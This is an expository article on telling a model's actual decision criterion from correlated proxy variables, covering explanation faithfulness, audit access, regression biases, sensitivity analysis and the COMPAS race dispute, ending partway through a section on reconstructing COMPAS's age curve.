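# Telling a Decision Criterion from Its Correlated Proxies in Explanations of Algorithmic Decisions

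## What it means for a decision to rest on a variable

Lenders, employers and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. A model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a result. The facts, such as income, age, address and repayment history, are called inputs, variables or features. The result, or output, is a yes or no, or a score that someone compares with a cutoff. People write some of these rules by hand. Many others come from machine-learning algorithms, which search past cases for patterns that predict an outcome. A learned rule can contain millions of numbers that nobody picked individually.

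An explanation of a decision is an account of why the model returned a particular output for a particular case. It may be a sentence on a refusal letter, a list of inputs with a number beside each, a simpler model that copies the outputs of the complicated one, or a paragraph that a language model generates about its own answer. Most explanations name one or more variables, but variables in real data are often correlated. People with steady jobs tend to own homes, and postal codes correlate with ethnicity in segregated cities. When two variables are correlated, an explanation can name the wrong one and still fit almost every decision on record. This problem is part of the long dispute over race in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

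### A lender that uses only income

A hypothetical lender approves every applicant who has a steady income and refuses everyone else. Its formula does not include home ownership. Half of all applicants have a steady income, half own a home, and 95% have either both or neither.

For 5% of applicants, only one of the two facts is true. Because each fact is true of exactly half of all applicants, this 5% must split evenly between renters with a steady income and homeowners without one.

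| Share of all applicants | Owns a home | Does not own a home |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 47.5%, all approved | 2.5%, all approved |
| No steady income | 2.5%, all refused | 47.5%, all refused |

So the lender approves 95% of homeowners (47.5 out of 50) and 5% of everyone else. Anyone who compared only those two rates would mistake home ownership for the deciding factor.

### Three claims in one phrase

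"The decision was based on X" can mean that the formula takes X as an input and responds to it, that the output varies with X because other inputs carry information about X, or that the designers chose X as their reason. Each claim can be true while the others are false, but people switch between them without noticing.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a precise test for whether a model with no randomness uses a variable. An input has influence if changing it alone changes the output for at least one setting of all the other inputs. Steady income passes this test because switching it from yes to no turns an approval into a refusal, while home ownership fails because switching it never changes the decision. A model can receive a value and ignore it, so a question about home ownership on the application form would not show that the model uses the answer. The decision criterion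 is the variable, or set of variables, whose value the model uses to compute the decision, which for this lender is steady income alone.

The claim that the output follows X is about a population as well as a formula. Probability notation separates the two by distinguishing conditioning from intervening. Conditioning on home ownership means selecting the applicants who own homes, and P(approve | owns) = 0.95. Intervening means setting the entry on every application to "owns" and leaving the rest of the form unchanged, and P(approve | do(owns)) = 0.5. Setting every entry to "does not own" gives the same figure. Home ownership is strong evidence of an applicant's income, and therefore of the decision, but changing the entry leaves incomes as they were, so the lender approves the same half of the applicants.

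A proxy is a variable correlated with another closely enough to stand in for it. Home ownership and steady income are equally good proxies for each other. Tschantz distinguishes a variable's capacity to stand in for another from a model's actual use of it, contrasting the statement that zip code is a proxy for race in lending with the similar statement that a scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race. Only the second describes the model. Home ownership can stand in for steady income, but the lender's model doesn't use it. The model uses steady income, which can also stand in for home ownership, so the lender's decisions divide owners from renters sharply.

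Opinions differ on whether the decisions are then "based on" home ownership. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, ask whether a variable with no effect of its own should count as an input when it is a statistical proxy for one that has an effect, and describe some methods that count it and others that do not. The philosopher Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, argues that we cannot fix the ethical problem with proxies until we settle what it means for an algorithm given only neutral features to decide on the basis of protected ones.

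Writers on discrimination often require more than correlation before they call a trait a proxy. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) locates the wrong in correlates of a protected class that also causally influence the output. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), as the legal scholar Hellman reports in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), count a trait as a proxy for a protected one only if it would stop predicting the outcome once an analyst controlled for the protected one. Membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease fits this definition, because it predicts insurance claims only through its correlation with the genes. Hellman objects that zip code in lending does not fit, because it also correlates with wealth and income and would still predict repayment with race held fixed, yet many people regard it as the standard example of a proxy for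 race. The plain correlational definition avoids building a judgment of wrongdoing into the word, but it makes proxies very common.

The designers' reason for choosing a variable is a fact about the designers, separate from the formula. Suppose a manager at the lender wanted to keep renters out, expected complaints about a rule on home ownership, and picked steady income because it would have nearly the same effect. A manager with no such motive could choose the same formula, and every decision would be the same. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls the deliberate version "masking", giving the example of an employer who screens out an ethnic group by postal code, and says the accidental version is probably more common. Prince and Schwarcz likewise note that a firm may discriminate by proxy unwittingly, knowing only that a neutral-looking practice gets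 good results.

A 1979 American case, which involved no computer, shows that the three claims are distinct. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference in hiring for state civil service jobs when, by Hellman's account, 97.7% of veterans were men. The rule used veteran status, but its results correlated with sex. The Supreme Court treated neither fact as decisive and asked whether the state had used veteran status with the intention of selecting men.

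### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity and faithfulness are two measures of an explanation's quality, and the difference between them corresponds to the difference between following a variable and using it. Fidelity is how often a surrogate model, a simpler model offered as an explanation of another, gives the same output as the model it explains. Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output. The rule "approve homeowners" has a fidelity of 95% as an explanation of the lender, but it is unfaithful because it gives a false description of how the lender decides.

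In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that human judges cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. For example, it is plausible that homeowners make good borrowers, so an explanation that wrongly cited home ownership would convince a loan officer as easily as the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. That seems right for complicated models, though naming the wrong variable is a worse fault than leaving out detail.

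Usage in the research literature is looser than these definitions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses "faithfulness", for an explanation that can simulate the model, to mean how closely it approximates the model's outputs, which is the same as fidelity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

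The result then depends on which inputs count as related. Someone who relied on "approve homeowners" would predict the lender's decision correctly for 95% of real applicants. If we reverse the home-ownership entry on each applicant's form and leave income unchanged, every prediction flips but no decision does, so the predictions are wrong for 95% of the forms. A behavioral test can catch an unfaithful explanation only if it includes cases where the usual correlation between the variables does not hold.

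For large models, such tests are often the best available. Nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches an answer, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so researchers assess faithfulness through indirect measures, each with its own assumptions.

### Logged decisions, query access and sight of the model

What an investigator can find out depends on what they have access to. Logged decisions are a fixed record of past inputs and outputs. Query access lets the investigator choose inputs and see what the model returns. Sight of the model means access to its internals, meaning either the formula itself or, in a neural network, the learned numbers (the weights) and the intermediate values it computes.

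The usual color terms do not exactly match these levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls query access "black-box", limited access to the internals "grey-box" and full access to them "white-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that holds the logs and prompts of a system it runs but cannot see the underlying model.

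Logged decisions can distinguish the two candidate criteria only when an applicant's income and home ownership point to different outcomes. A log of 1,000 decisions should contain about 50 such cases, and the decision will match income in all of them. A log of 20 should contain one, but has roughly a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing none, in which case both criteria fit the record perfectly. The form of the record also matters. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) distinguishes individual records that include the model's outputs from records without them and from aggregated statistics. An auditor who received only approval rates by home ownership would see 95% for owners and 5% for non-owners, but could not see the individual cases needed to distinguish the criteria.

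With query access, the investigator no longer depends on luck. She can submit two applications that differ only in home ownership, and then two that differ only in income. Two yes/no facts allow only four possible applications, so four queries cover every case. Real models are harder to test exhaustively, since thirty yes/no inputs allow more than a billion combinations. Casper and colleagues stress that testers must therefore use rules of thumb to choose which inputs to try. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) still regard query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it yields evidence about the model in use and about situations that have not yet arisen. However, New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools, which Cen and Alur take as their case study, make historical data the default and allow test data only where there is too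 little historical data for a statistically significant result.

Seeing the model settles the lender's case because the formula fits on one line, but it helps less in other cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model may be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for any human to understand, and disclosure removes only the secrecy.

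More access to the model does not answer every version of the question. Finding out whether approvals follow home ownership takes data on the applicants, because the lender's formula contains no information about how many earners own homes. The formula also cannot show why the manager chose income. Cen and Alur note that a trained model alone gives no insight into its developers' reasoning, and evidence of that reasoning has to come from documents, design records and testimony.

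### Why the difference matters

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help the person judged to understand the decision, contest it, and change the result next time. In its example, a refused borrower learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. This statement holds all other variables constant, so it is a claim about what the formula uses. If the lender's formula doesn't use home ownership, "You would have been approved if you owned a home" is false of every applicant it refuses. Someone who believed it might save for years to buy a home and then be refused again. Even a correct reason is of limited use, because it helps only if the person can make the suggested change and the model stays the same in the meantime, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual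 Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues.

Contesting a past decision requires different information than improving a future one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that the variables useful for a challenge are often hard or impossible for a person to change, such as race or age, whereas advice about the future is useful only if it concerns things the person can change. They also describe an applicant refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for her. The invented lender would make a similar mistake if it recorded a steady earner's income as unsteady. If the refusal letter gives home ownership as the reason, she checks that entry, finds it accurate and gives up without discovering the error in her income record.

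An auditor usually wants to know whether the decision-maker used a forbidden ground. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts decisions. If home ownership were one, the gap between 95% and 5% would be a serious matter for renters, but it would not show that the lender had used ownership. In Hellman's summary, American law requires a much stronger justification for treating people differently on the basis of a protected trait than for applying a neutral rule with unequal effects. An auditor who mistakes the proxy for the criterion therefore makes the wrong accusation. The mistake can also protect a lender that did decide by home ownership, because the lender could give steady income as its reason and 95% of its decisions would be consistent with that.

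A developer has to worry about what happens when the correlation weakens. Huang and Grote mention models that do very well in training but fail in use, because the population has changed or because the model relied on confounding information, a pattern in the data that does not reflect what the developer meant it to learn. Suppose house prices rise until steady income and home ownership agree for only 70% of applicants, though half still have a steady income and half still own a home. The lender's formula still approves everyone with a steady income and nobody else. A formula based on home ownership would have made almost the same decisions before the change, but the share of its approvals going to people without a steady income would rise from 5% to 30%.

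## How regression assigns one variable's effect to another

For an investigator who has only logged decisions, the usual tool is regression, which fits a formula to the record. She chooses a list of variables x1, x2 and so on, and software finds the numbers a, b1, b2, … that bring

score ≈ a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

as close as possible to the real scores, measured by the sum of the squared errors. The numbers b1 and b2 are coefficients. The coefficient on x1 estimates how much the score differs between two people who are one unit apart in x1 and equal in every other variable on the list. Analysts say that they "control for" those other variables. If x1 is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, its coefficient is the score gap between members and non-members who match on the controls.

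*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) reports that hundreds of studies have tested for bias this way, in fields including education, policing and medicine. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS used the same method. Regression can give a group a nonzero coefficient even when the score ignores group membership, though readers often take such a coefficient as a sign that the decision-maker used the group.

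### What a missing variable does to a coefficient

Suppose a model computes score = b1·x1 + b2·x2, and an analyst who has no data on x2 regresses the score on x1 alone. The two inputs are correlated, so x1 carries information about x2. A straight line fitted to the relation between them gives

x2 = c + d·x1 + r,

where the slope d is the average change in x2 per unit of x1, and r is the part of x2 that the line misses. A least-squares line always leaves an r that is uncorrelated with x1. Putting this expression into the model's formula in place of x2 gives

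score = b2·c + (b1 + b2·d)·x1 + b2·r.

The last term is uncorrelated with x1 and cannot change the slope, so the analyst's coefficient on x1 is b1 + b2·d instead of b1. The extra b2·d is omitted-variable bias, the error in one variable's estimated effect when the analyst leaves out a correlated variable that also affects the outcome. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that statisticians call this result Cochran's formula, after work published in 1938.

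The bias disappears if either b2 or d is zero. The model's formula fixes b2, but d depends on the population. An investigator with query access can make d zero by choosing values of x1 and x2 independently of each other, but one who has only logs can't change the d in the logged data. For the lender who approves on income alone, b1 (home ownership) is 0 and b2 (income) is 1. The share of people with a steady income is 95% among owners and 5% among everyone else, so d = 0.9. A regression of approvals on home ownership alone therefore gives ownership a coefficient of 0.9.

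The same error can occur when an analyst regresses a risk score on group membership. Suppose a score is two points for each prior arrest and nothing else, and that members of group B average three prior arrests while members of group W average one. Then b1 = 0, b2 = 2 and d = 3 − 1 = 2, so a regression that doesn't control for arrests gives group B a coefficient of 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. Controlling for accurate arrest counts reduces the coefficient to zero.

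Omitting one variable can also hide the effect of another that the model does use. If the score were two points per arrest, minus four points for anyone in group B, both groups would average 2. An analyst without arrest data would then find no group effect, even though the score uses group membership directly.

### Controls with errors in them

Analysts often have only an imperfect record of the variable the model used. Suppose the score uses the true number of arrests, but the analyst's records contain random errors that average zero and are equally large in both groups. Suppose also that the records have a reliability of 0.5 within each group, meaning that half the variance in recorded arrests comes from real differences between people and half from error.

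Within a group, someone with one more recorded arrest than another person then actually has, on average, only half an arrest more, and so scores one point higher instead of two. The regression therefore gives each recorded arrest a coefficient of 1. The errors cancel out in the group averages, which are still 3 and 1, so recorded arrests account for 1 × 2 = 2 points of the four-point gap. The other two points become the group's coefficient. In general, the leftover is (1 − reliability) × b2 × d, which here is (1 − 0.5) × 2 × 2 = 2. At a reliability of 0.9, it would still be 0.4.

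Collecting more cases does not reduce this leftover. It only narrows the margin of error around it, which makes a false group effect look more certain. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, examined the problem in psychology, where researchers often claim that one trait predicts an outcome over and above a related trait. In their simulations, false positive rates approached 100% in some cases and were highest with large samples and moderate reliability. Oddly, moderate reliability did more harm than low reliability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* uses a derivation that lets the two variables differ in reliability, and on that basis calls a pattern of this kind an artifact. In the arrest example, where only the control contains errors, the false effect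 falls steadily as reliability improves.

### Controls with the wrong shape

Controlling for a variable can fail even when it is measured without error, if the regression assumes the wrong shape for its relationship to the outcome. For example, a score might depend only on age, with 10 points at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. Half of group B is 20 and the other half is 40, while everyone in group W is 30. Both groups have an average age of 30, but group B averages 6 points and group W averages 4.

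An analyst who adds age to the regression in the ordinary way fits a straight line. In group B, the line falls from 10 points at age 20 to 2 points at age 40, passing through 6 at age 30. The members of group W, who are all 30, score 4. The regression attributes the 2-point difference to membership in group B, although age alone determined every score.

Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for checking regressions, treat a misshapen control as one more omitted variable, and the arithmetic bears them out. The true rule is

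score = 4 − 0.4·(age − 30) + 0.02·(age − 30)².

The straight-line control leaves out the squared term, which has a coefficient of 0.02 and averages 100 in group B and 0 in group W. The bias is 0.02 × 100 = 2.

Adding the squared term would not help with these data, because it equals 100 for every member of group B and 0 for every member of group W, so it duplicates the group label. A curved rule about age and a straight rule with a two-point penalty for group B fit the log equally well. A single 30-year-old in group B would distinguish the two rules, and an investigator with query access could submit an invented case.

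### Inputs that nearly coincide

Real data rarely contain exact duplicates of a variable but often contain near-duplicates. A variable's coefficient depends only on the part of that variable that the other variables in the regression do not predict. If the others predict a share R² of its variance, only the remaining 1 − R² is left to estimate the coefficient from. The variance of the estimate is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be if the variable were uncorrelated with the others. Statisticians call this multiplier the variance inflation factor.

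When R² is 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 10, and the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, becomes √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Suppose an analyst estimates a group coefficient of 2. Without the correlation, the standard error would have been 0.5 and the 95% interval would have run from about 1 to 3. With the correlation, the interval runs from about −1.1 to 5.1, which is compatible with a large effect, no effect or a modest effect in the other direction. The analyst would need ten times as many cases to regain the original precision.

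Variance inflation makes estimates less precise but leaves them centered on the right value. Analysts may be tempted to drop one of two similar variables, which narrows the interval but centers it on b1 + b2·d instead of b1. Correlation between inputs inflates variance only when there is noise. If a regression included everything a score uses, measured accurately and in the right functional form, it would recover the formula exactly, even from inputs correlated at 0.99, but an analyst working from logs seldom knows that her list of inputs is complete.

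### Controlling for too much

"Kitchen-sink" regression, which controls for every available variable to avoid omitted-variable bias, can produce the opposite error. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this error included-variable bias. It occurs when a control is a close proxy for the group and so absorbs the disparity the analyst is trying to measure. Jung and colleagues give the example of a study of gender bias that controls for voice pitch.

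Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues take their main legal example from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which sharply limited the promotion of Black employees. The Court found that the requirement had little relation to job performance and held it unlawful, whatever the company's motive. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the study with Johann Gaebler as an added author, turns the case into a small model. Only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chances rise with experience. Half the employees are Black, half have a diploma, and the correlation between being Black and having a diploma is ρ.

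With ρ = −0.4, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma, and the company promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of white employees. A regression that controls for both experience and the diploma gives race a coefficient of exactly zero. If the regression omits the diploma, the coefficient is ρ/2 = −0.2, the full gap of 20 percentage points between the promotion rates.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The zero, from the regression that includes the diploma, shows that the promotion rule does not use race, so a study of the decision criterion needs to include the diploma. The −0.2 measures the rule's effect on Black employees, which was the Court's concern, and including the diploma would hide that effect. Neither regression shows why the company adopted the rule. Jung and colleagues note that a regression controlling for neighborhood would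 find no racial discrimination in redlining, the historical refusal of mortgages to people in minority neighborhoods, even though lenders discriminated through their choice of neighborhoods.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Most controls are harder to classify than a diploma that is irrelevant to the job. A zip code, for example, may be a proxy for race and also contain legitimate information about risk. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level, though that level is hard to set in practice. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which counts a variable only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision is supposed to be about. The analyst first estimates each person's risk from every available variable, including race. She then regresses the decisions on group membership and that single risk estimate, and checks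 how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

The 2019 version of the study applied the method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers decided whether to frisk each person, and the legitimate purpose of a frisk was to find weapons. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether a frisk would turn up a weapon, and used it to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. The table gives the odds of being frisked, relative to the odds for white people, under different sets of controls.

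| Controls | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded circumstances before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk widened the raw gap because white people who were stopped were more likely to have a weapon. An estimated 2.7% of them had one, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people who were stopped. The kitchen-sink regression gives a low figure because it controls for entries such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but barely predict weapons.

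The risk-adjusted figures do not show that officers used race. Jung and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 10 million stops based on the real ones, with the probability of a frisk depending on the recorded circumstances but not on race. At equal risk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of a frisk. In a sample of 100,000 of these stops, risk-adjusted regression recovered those figures almost exactly. Kitchen-sink regression found roughly equal frisk rates, which is the right result for an investigator asking whether race was part of the criterion.

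The method also depends on accurate risk estimates, but the records show whether someone had a weapon only if an officer frisked them. Officers may have reacted to nervous answers or other cues they did not record, in which case the people they frisked were riskier than the records indicate. To test whether this could explain the disparities, the researchers assumed an unrecorded factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. The later version instead sets a limit on the average error in the risk estimates. An average error of 0.7 percentage points, against an average risk of 1.7%, could reverse the disparity in the precincts with the largest share of non-white stops, though the citywide result is less sensitive to such errors.

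Sometimes the way an institution assigns cases removes the problem. New York City's courts assign judges to bail hearings more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this to estimate average misconduct risk for Black and white defendants without having to observe everything a judge sees. They attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions and the rest to differences in risk.

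### How strong a missing variable would have to be

Without such an accident of design, nobody can calculate the bias from a variable that nobody recorded. It is possible, though, to calculate how strong the variable would have to be to explain a result away. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the omitted-variable formula for this purpose. For a group coefficient, the size of the bias is

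√( R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ) × (σ_Y / σ_D).

R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the score that the missing variable explains, after accounting for the group and the controls. R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that it explains, after accounting for the controls. The analyst can compute σ_Y and σ_D, the standard deviations of these remaining variations, from the data. Only the two R² values are unknown, and the analyst can try different assumptions about them.

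The arrest score shows how to use the formula and how it can mislead. Suppose the groups are equally large and arrests have a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The score then has a standard deviation of 4 within each group and group membership has a standard deviation of 0.5, so σ_Y/σ_D = 8. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting a "robustness value", the smallest share that a missing variable would have to explain of both the score and group membership to reduce the coefficient to zero. The group coefficient of 4 is entirely false, but its robustness value is 39%, and few variables explain that much of both. Arrests explain only 20% of the variation in group membership, but they explain all of the variation in the score that group membership leaves unexplained, and √(1 × 0.2/0.8) × 8 = 4. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026)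 notes, a missing variable can reduce the coefficient to zero while explaining less than the robustness value of one of the two, if it explains more than that of the other.

In an audit of a computer model, a single missing variable could easily explain all the remaining variation in the outcome, because that variable may be the decision criterion itself. This rarely happens in studies of human behavior. Auditors would therefore do better to start from the scenario that Cinelli and Hazlett treat as extreme, in which R²_Y is 1. The missing variable then needs to explain only 20% of group membership to reduce the coefficient in the example to zero.

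Analysts often judge whether such a strength is plausible by comparing the missing variable with one they have, for instance by supposing it is twice as strong as age. Cinelli and colleagues warn that putting the known variable's R² values straight into the formula can seriously understate the bias, and they provide a corrected comparison. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can also give wrong conclusions about how robust a result is when the missing variable is correlated with the controls.

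In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) extended the bounds on bias from a missing variable to flexible machine-learning models, where there may be no single coefficient to correct. They also show that a strong missing variable need not cause bias. In one of their examples, it fully determines the variable under study and explains all the remaining variation in the outcome, but the two errors it introduces are uncorrelated. Controls that explain the outcome reduce the possible bias, while controls that predict the variable under study increase it. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* reports this second effect in data on smoking and lung cancer. As smoking became more closely tied to social class, estimates from recent data became more sensitive to unmeasured differences between smokers and non-smokers.

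With all of these methods, the analyst must decide how strong a missing variable could reasonably be. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that this usually means judging the likely size of the bias directly. An auditor can sometimes base that judgment on documents, such as a vendor's list of inputs, which would show whether the score uses something the log does not record.

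## The dispute over race in COMPAS risk scores

The dispute over race in COMPAS has relied almost entirely on logged decisions. Outsiders have had the scores of several thousand defendants, part of each defendant's record and a general description of the formula, but not the formula itself. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica ran a regression on these data and reported that Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. Three researchers at Duke University later worked with the same scores and concluded that race need not matter much beyond age and criminal history. Neither side had defendants' answers to most of the questions used to calculate the score.

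### What COMPAS computes

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in the late 1990s. Criminal justice agencies use it when deciding whom to release and how closely to supervise them. Its questionnaire has 137 items and requires an interview, according to *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a fact sheet from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. Some items come from criminal records, while others ask about school, work, family and living situation.

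Most of these items measure a person's needs to help officers plan treatment and supervision, and they do not affect the risk scores. When a 2018 journal article described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, the company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six, but it did not list them there.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives a formula for one of the two main risk scores, the risk of a new violent offense. The guide prints every weight as "w" and gives no values. With the weights numbered, the formula is

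violence score = −w1·(age) − w2·(age at first arrest) + w3·(history of violence) + w4·(vocational and educational problems) + w5·(history of noncompliance).

The last three terms are subscales that each combine several items into one number. The other main score estimates the risk of any new offense and uses a different set of subscales. In the Duke study, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) matched the subscales to their questionnaire items and counted how many of those items they could compute from public data.

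| Subscale | Used in | Items | Items available to Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General score | 4 | 4 |
| Substance abuse | General score | 10 | 0 |
| Vocational/educational | Both scores | 12 | 0 |
| History of violence | Violence score | 9 | 8 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence score | 5 | 3 |

By this count, each score uses 26 items as well as the two ages. The public data covered 11 of these items for the violence score and four for the general score.

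The software converts each raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by ranking the person against a reference group of offenders. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Age has a large effect on the violence score. The guide describes a 51-year-old man with several past arrests for violence who was first arrested for any offense at 33. His violence score is 3. With the same record, he would score 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. The legal scholars Stevenson and Slobogin analyzed the violence score in 2018 and estimated that age alone explains almost 60% of its variation.

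Race does not appear in the published formula or among the subscale items. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article whose subtitle called the software "biased against blacks", also reported that the questionnaire does not ask about race. If the documents are right, race is not part of the decision criterion. The scores could still correlate with race through other inputs, such as the school grades, suspensions and employment status in the vocational and educational subscale.

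### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records from the county clerk's office.

The main regression covered 6,172 defendants, including 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. Its outcome was whether a defendant's general score was medium or high rather than low. The controls were sex, age in three bands, the number of prior offenses, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the defendant committed a new offense in the next two years.

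ProPublica used logistic regression because the outcome is yes or no. This method adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Adding 0.477 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^0.477, or about 1.61.

ProPublica reported the result as "45 percent more likely", which is a statement about probabilities. The conversion needs a starting point, and ProPublica's figure matches the regression's baseline defendant, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no new offense in the following two years. The regression's constant, −1.526, is the log odds of a medium or high score for this man:

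- White baseline defendant: 1/(1 + e^1.526) = 17.9%
- Black defendant, otherwise the same: 1/(1 + e^(1.526 − 0.477)) = 25.9%

The second probability is 1.45 times the first. For the violence score, which ProPublica analyzed in a smaller sample of 4,020 people, the coefficient was 0.659 and the constant was −2.243. The same calculation gives probabilities of 9.6% and 17.0%, which are the basis for the claim that Black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher violence score.

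These percentages apply only to the baseline defendant. For a man under 25 with two prior offenses, the general regression predicts a 58% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 69% if he is Black. The coefficient is still 0.477, but the relative increase is now 19%.

The control for later offenses is strange, because nobody knows a defendant's future when the software computes the score. ProPublica included it to compare people who turned out equally law-abiding. That makes sense for studying whether the scores are fair. But a regression meant to recover the formula would include its inputs, and ProPublica's had no data on schooling, employment or drug use.

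### The separate argument about error rates

ProPublica's best-known finding came from a comparison of error rates, not from the regression. In its sample of 7,214 defendants, among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores predicted equally well for both groups. On ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also argued in a 2016 rejoinder that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown bias.

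Both sets of figures can be correct, because of an identity that holds for any yes/no prediction:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of its higher-scoring members who reoffend, and m is the share of its reoffenders with low scores. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if v and m had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A score can equalize v, m and the false positive rate across groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score makes no errors.

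A gap in error rates also reveals little about which variables a score uses. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a new arrest only for people aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The rule uses only age, but the median age at assessment in Broward County was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling the rule as "unfair" as COMPAS. ProPublica found a 21-point gap in false positive rates for COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that COMPAS looks worse than the age rule.

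### Reconstructing the age curve

Because so many items were missing, a regression of the scores on the available variables could have given them all the wrong coefficients. Rudin and colleagues instead looked for defendants whose scores should depend only on age.

According to the guide, current age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower a score. The researchers assumed that each subscale adds either nothing or a positive amount. A person with no criminal history and no problems on the other subscales should therefore get zero from all of them. If this is also the person's first arrest, age at first arrest equals current age, which is the highest it can be. Nobody of the same age can score lower, so the lowest raw score at each age should show the effect of age alone. This reasoning works even if the missing items are correlated with age, as long as at least one such person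 exists at most ages.

If the guide's formula were literally correct, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found a bend. They first fitted a smooth curve along the lower edge and, for each score, removed fewer than ten people who fell clearly below it, assuming their recorded ages were wrong. They then fitted connected straight segments to the data for people with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first, 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violence score.

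| Score | Age range | Fall in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | 0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | 0.033 |
| General | Over 50 | 0.021 |
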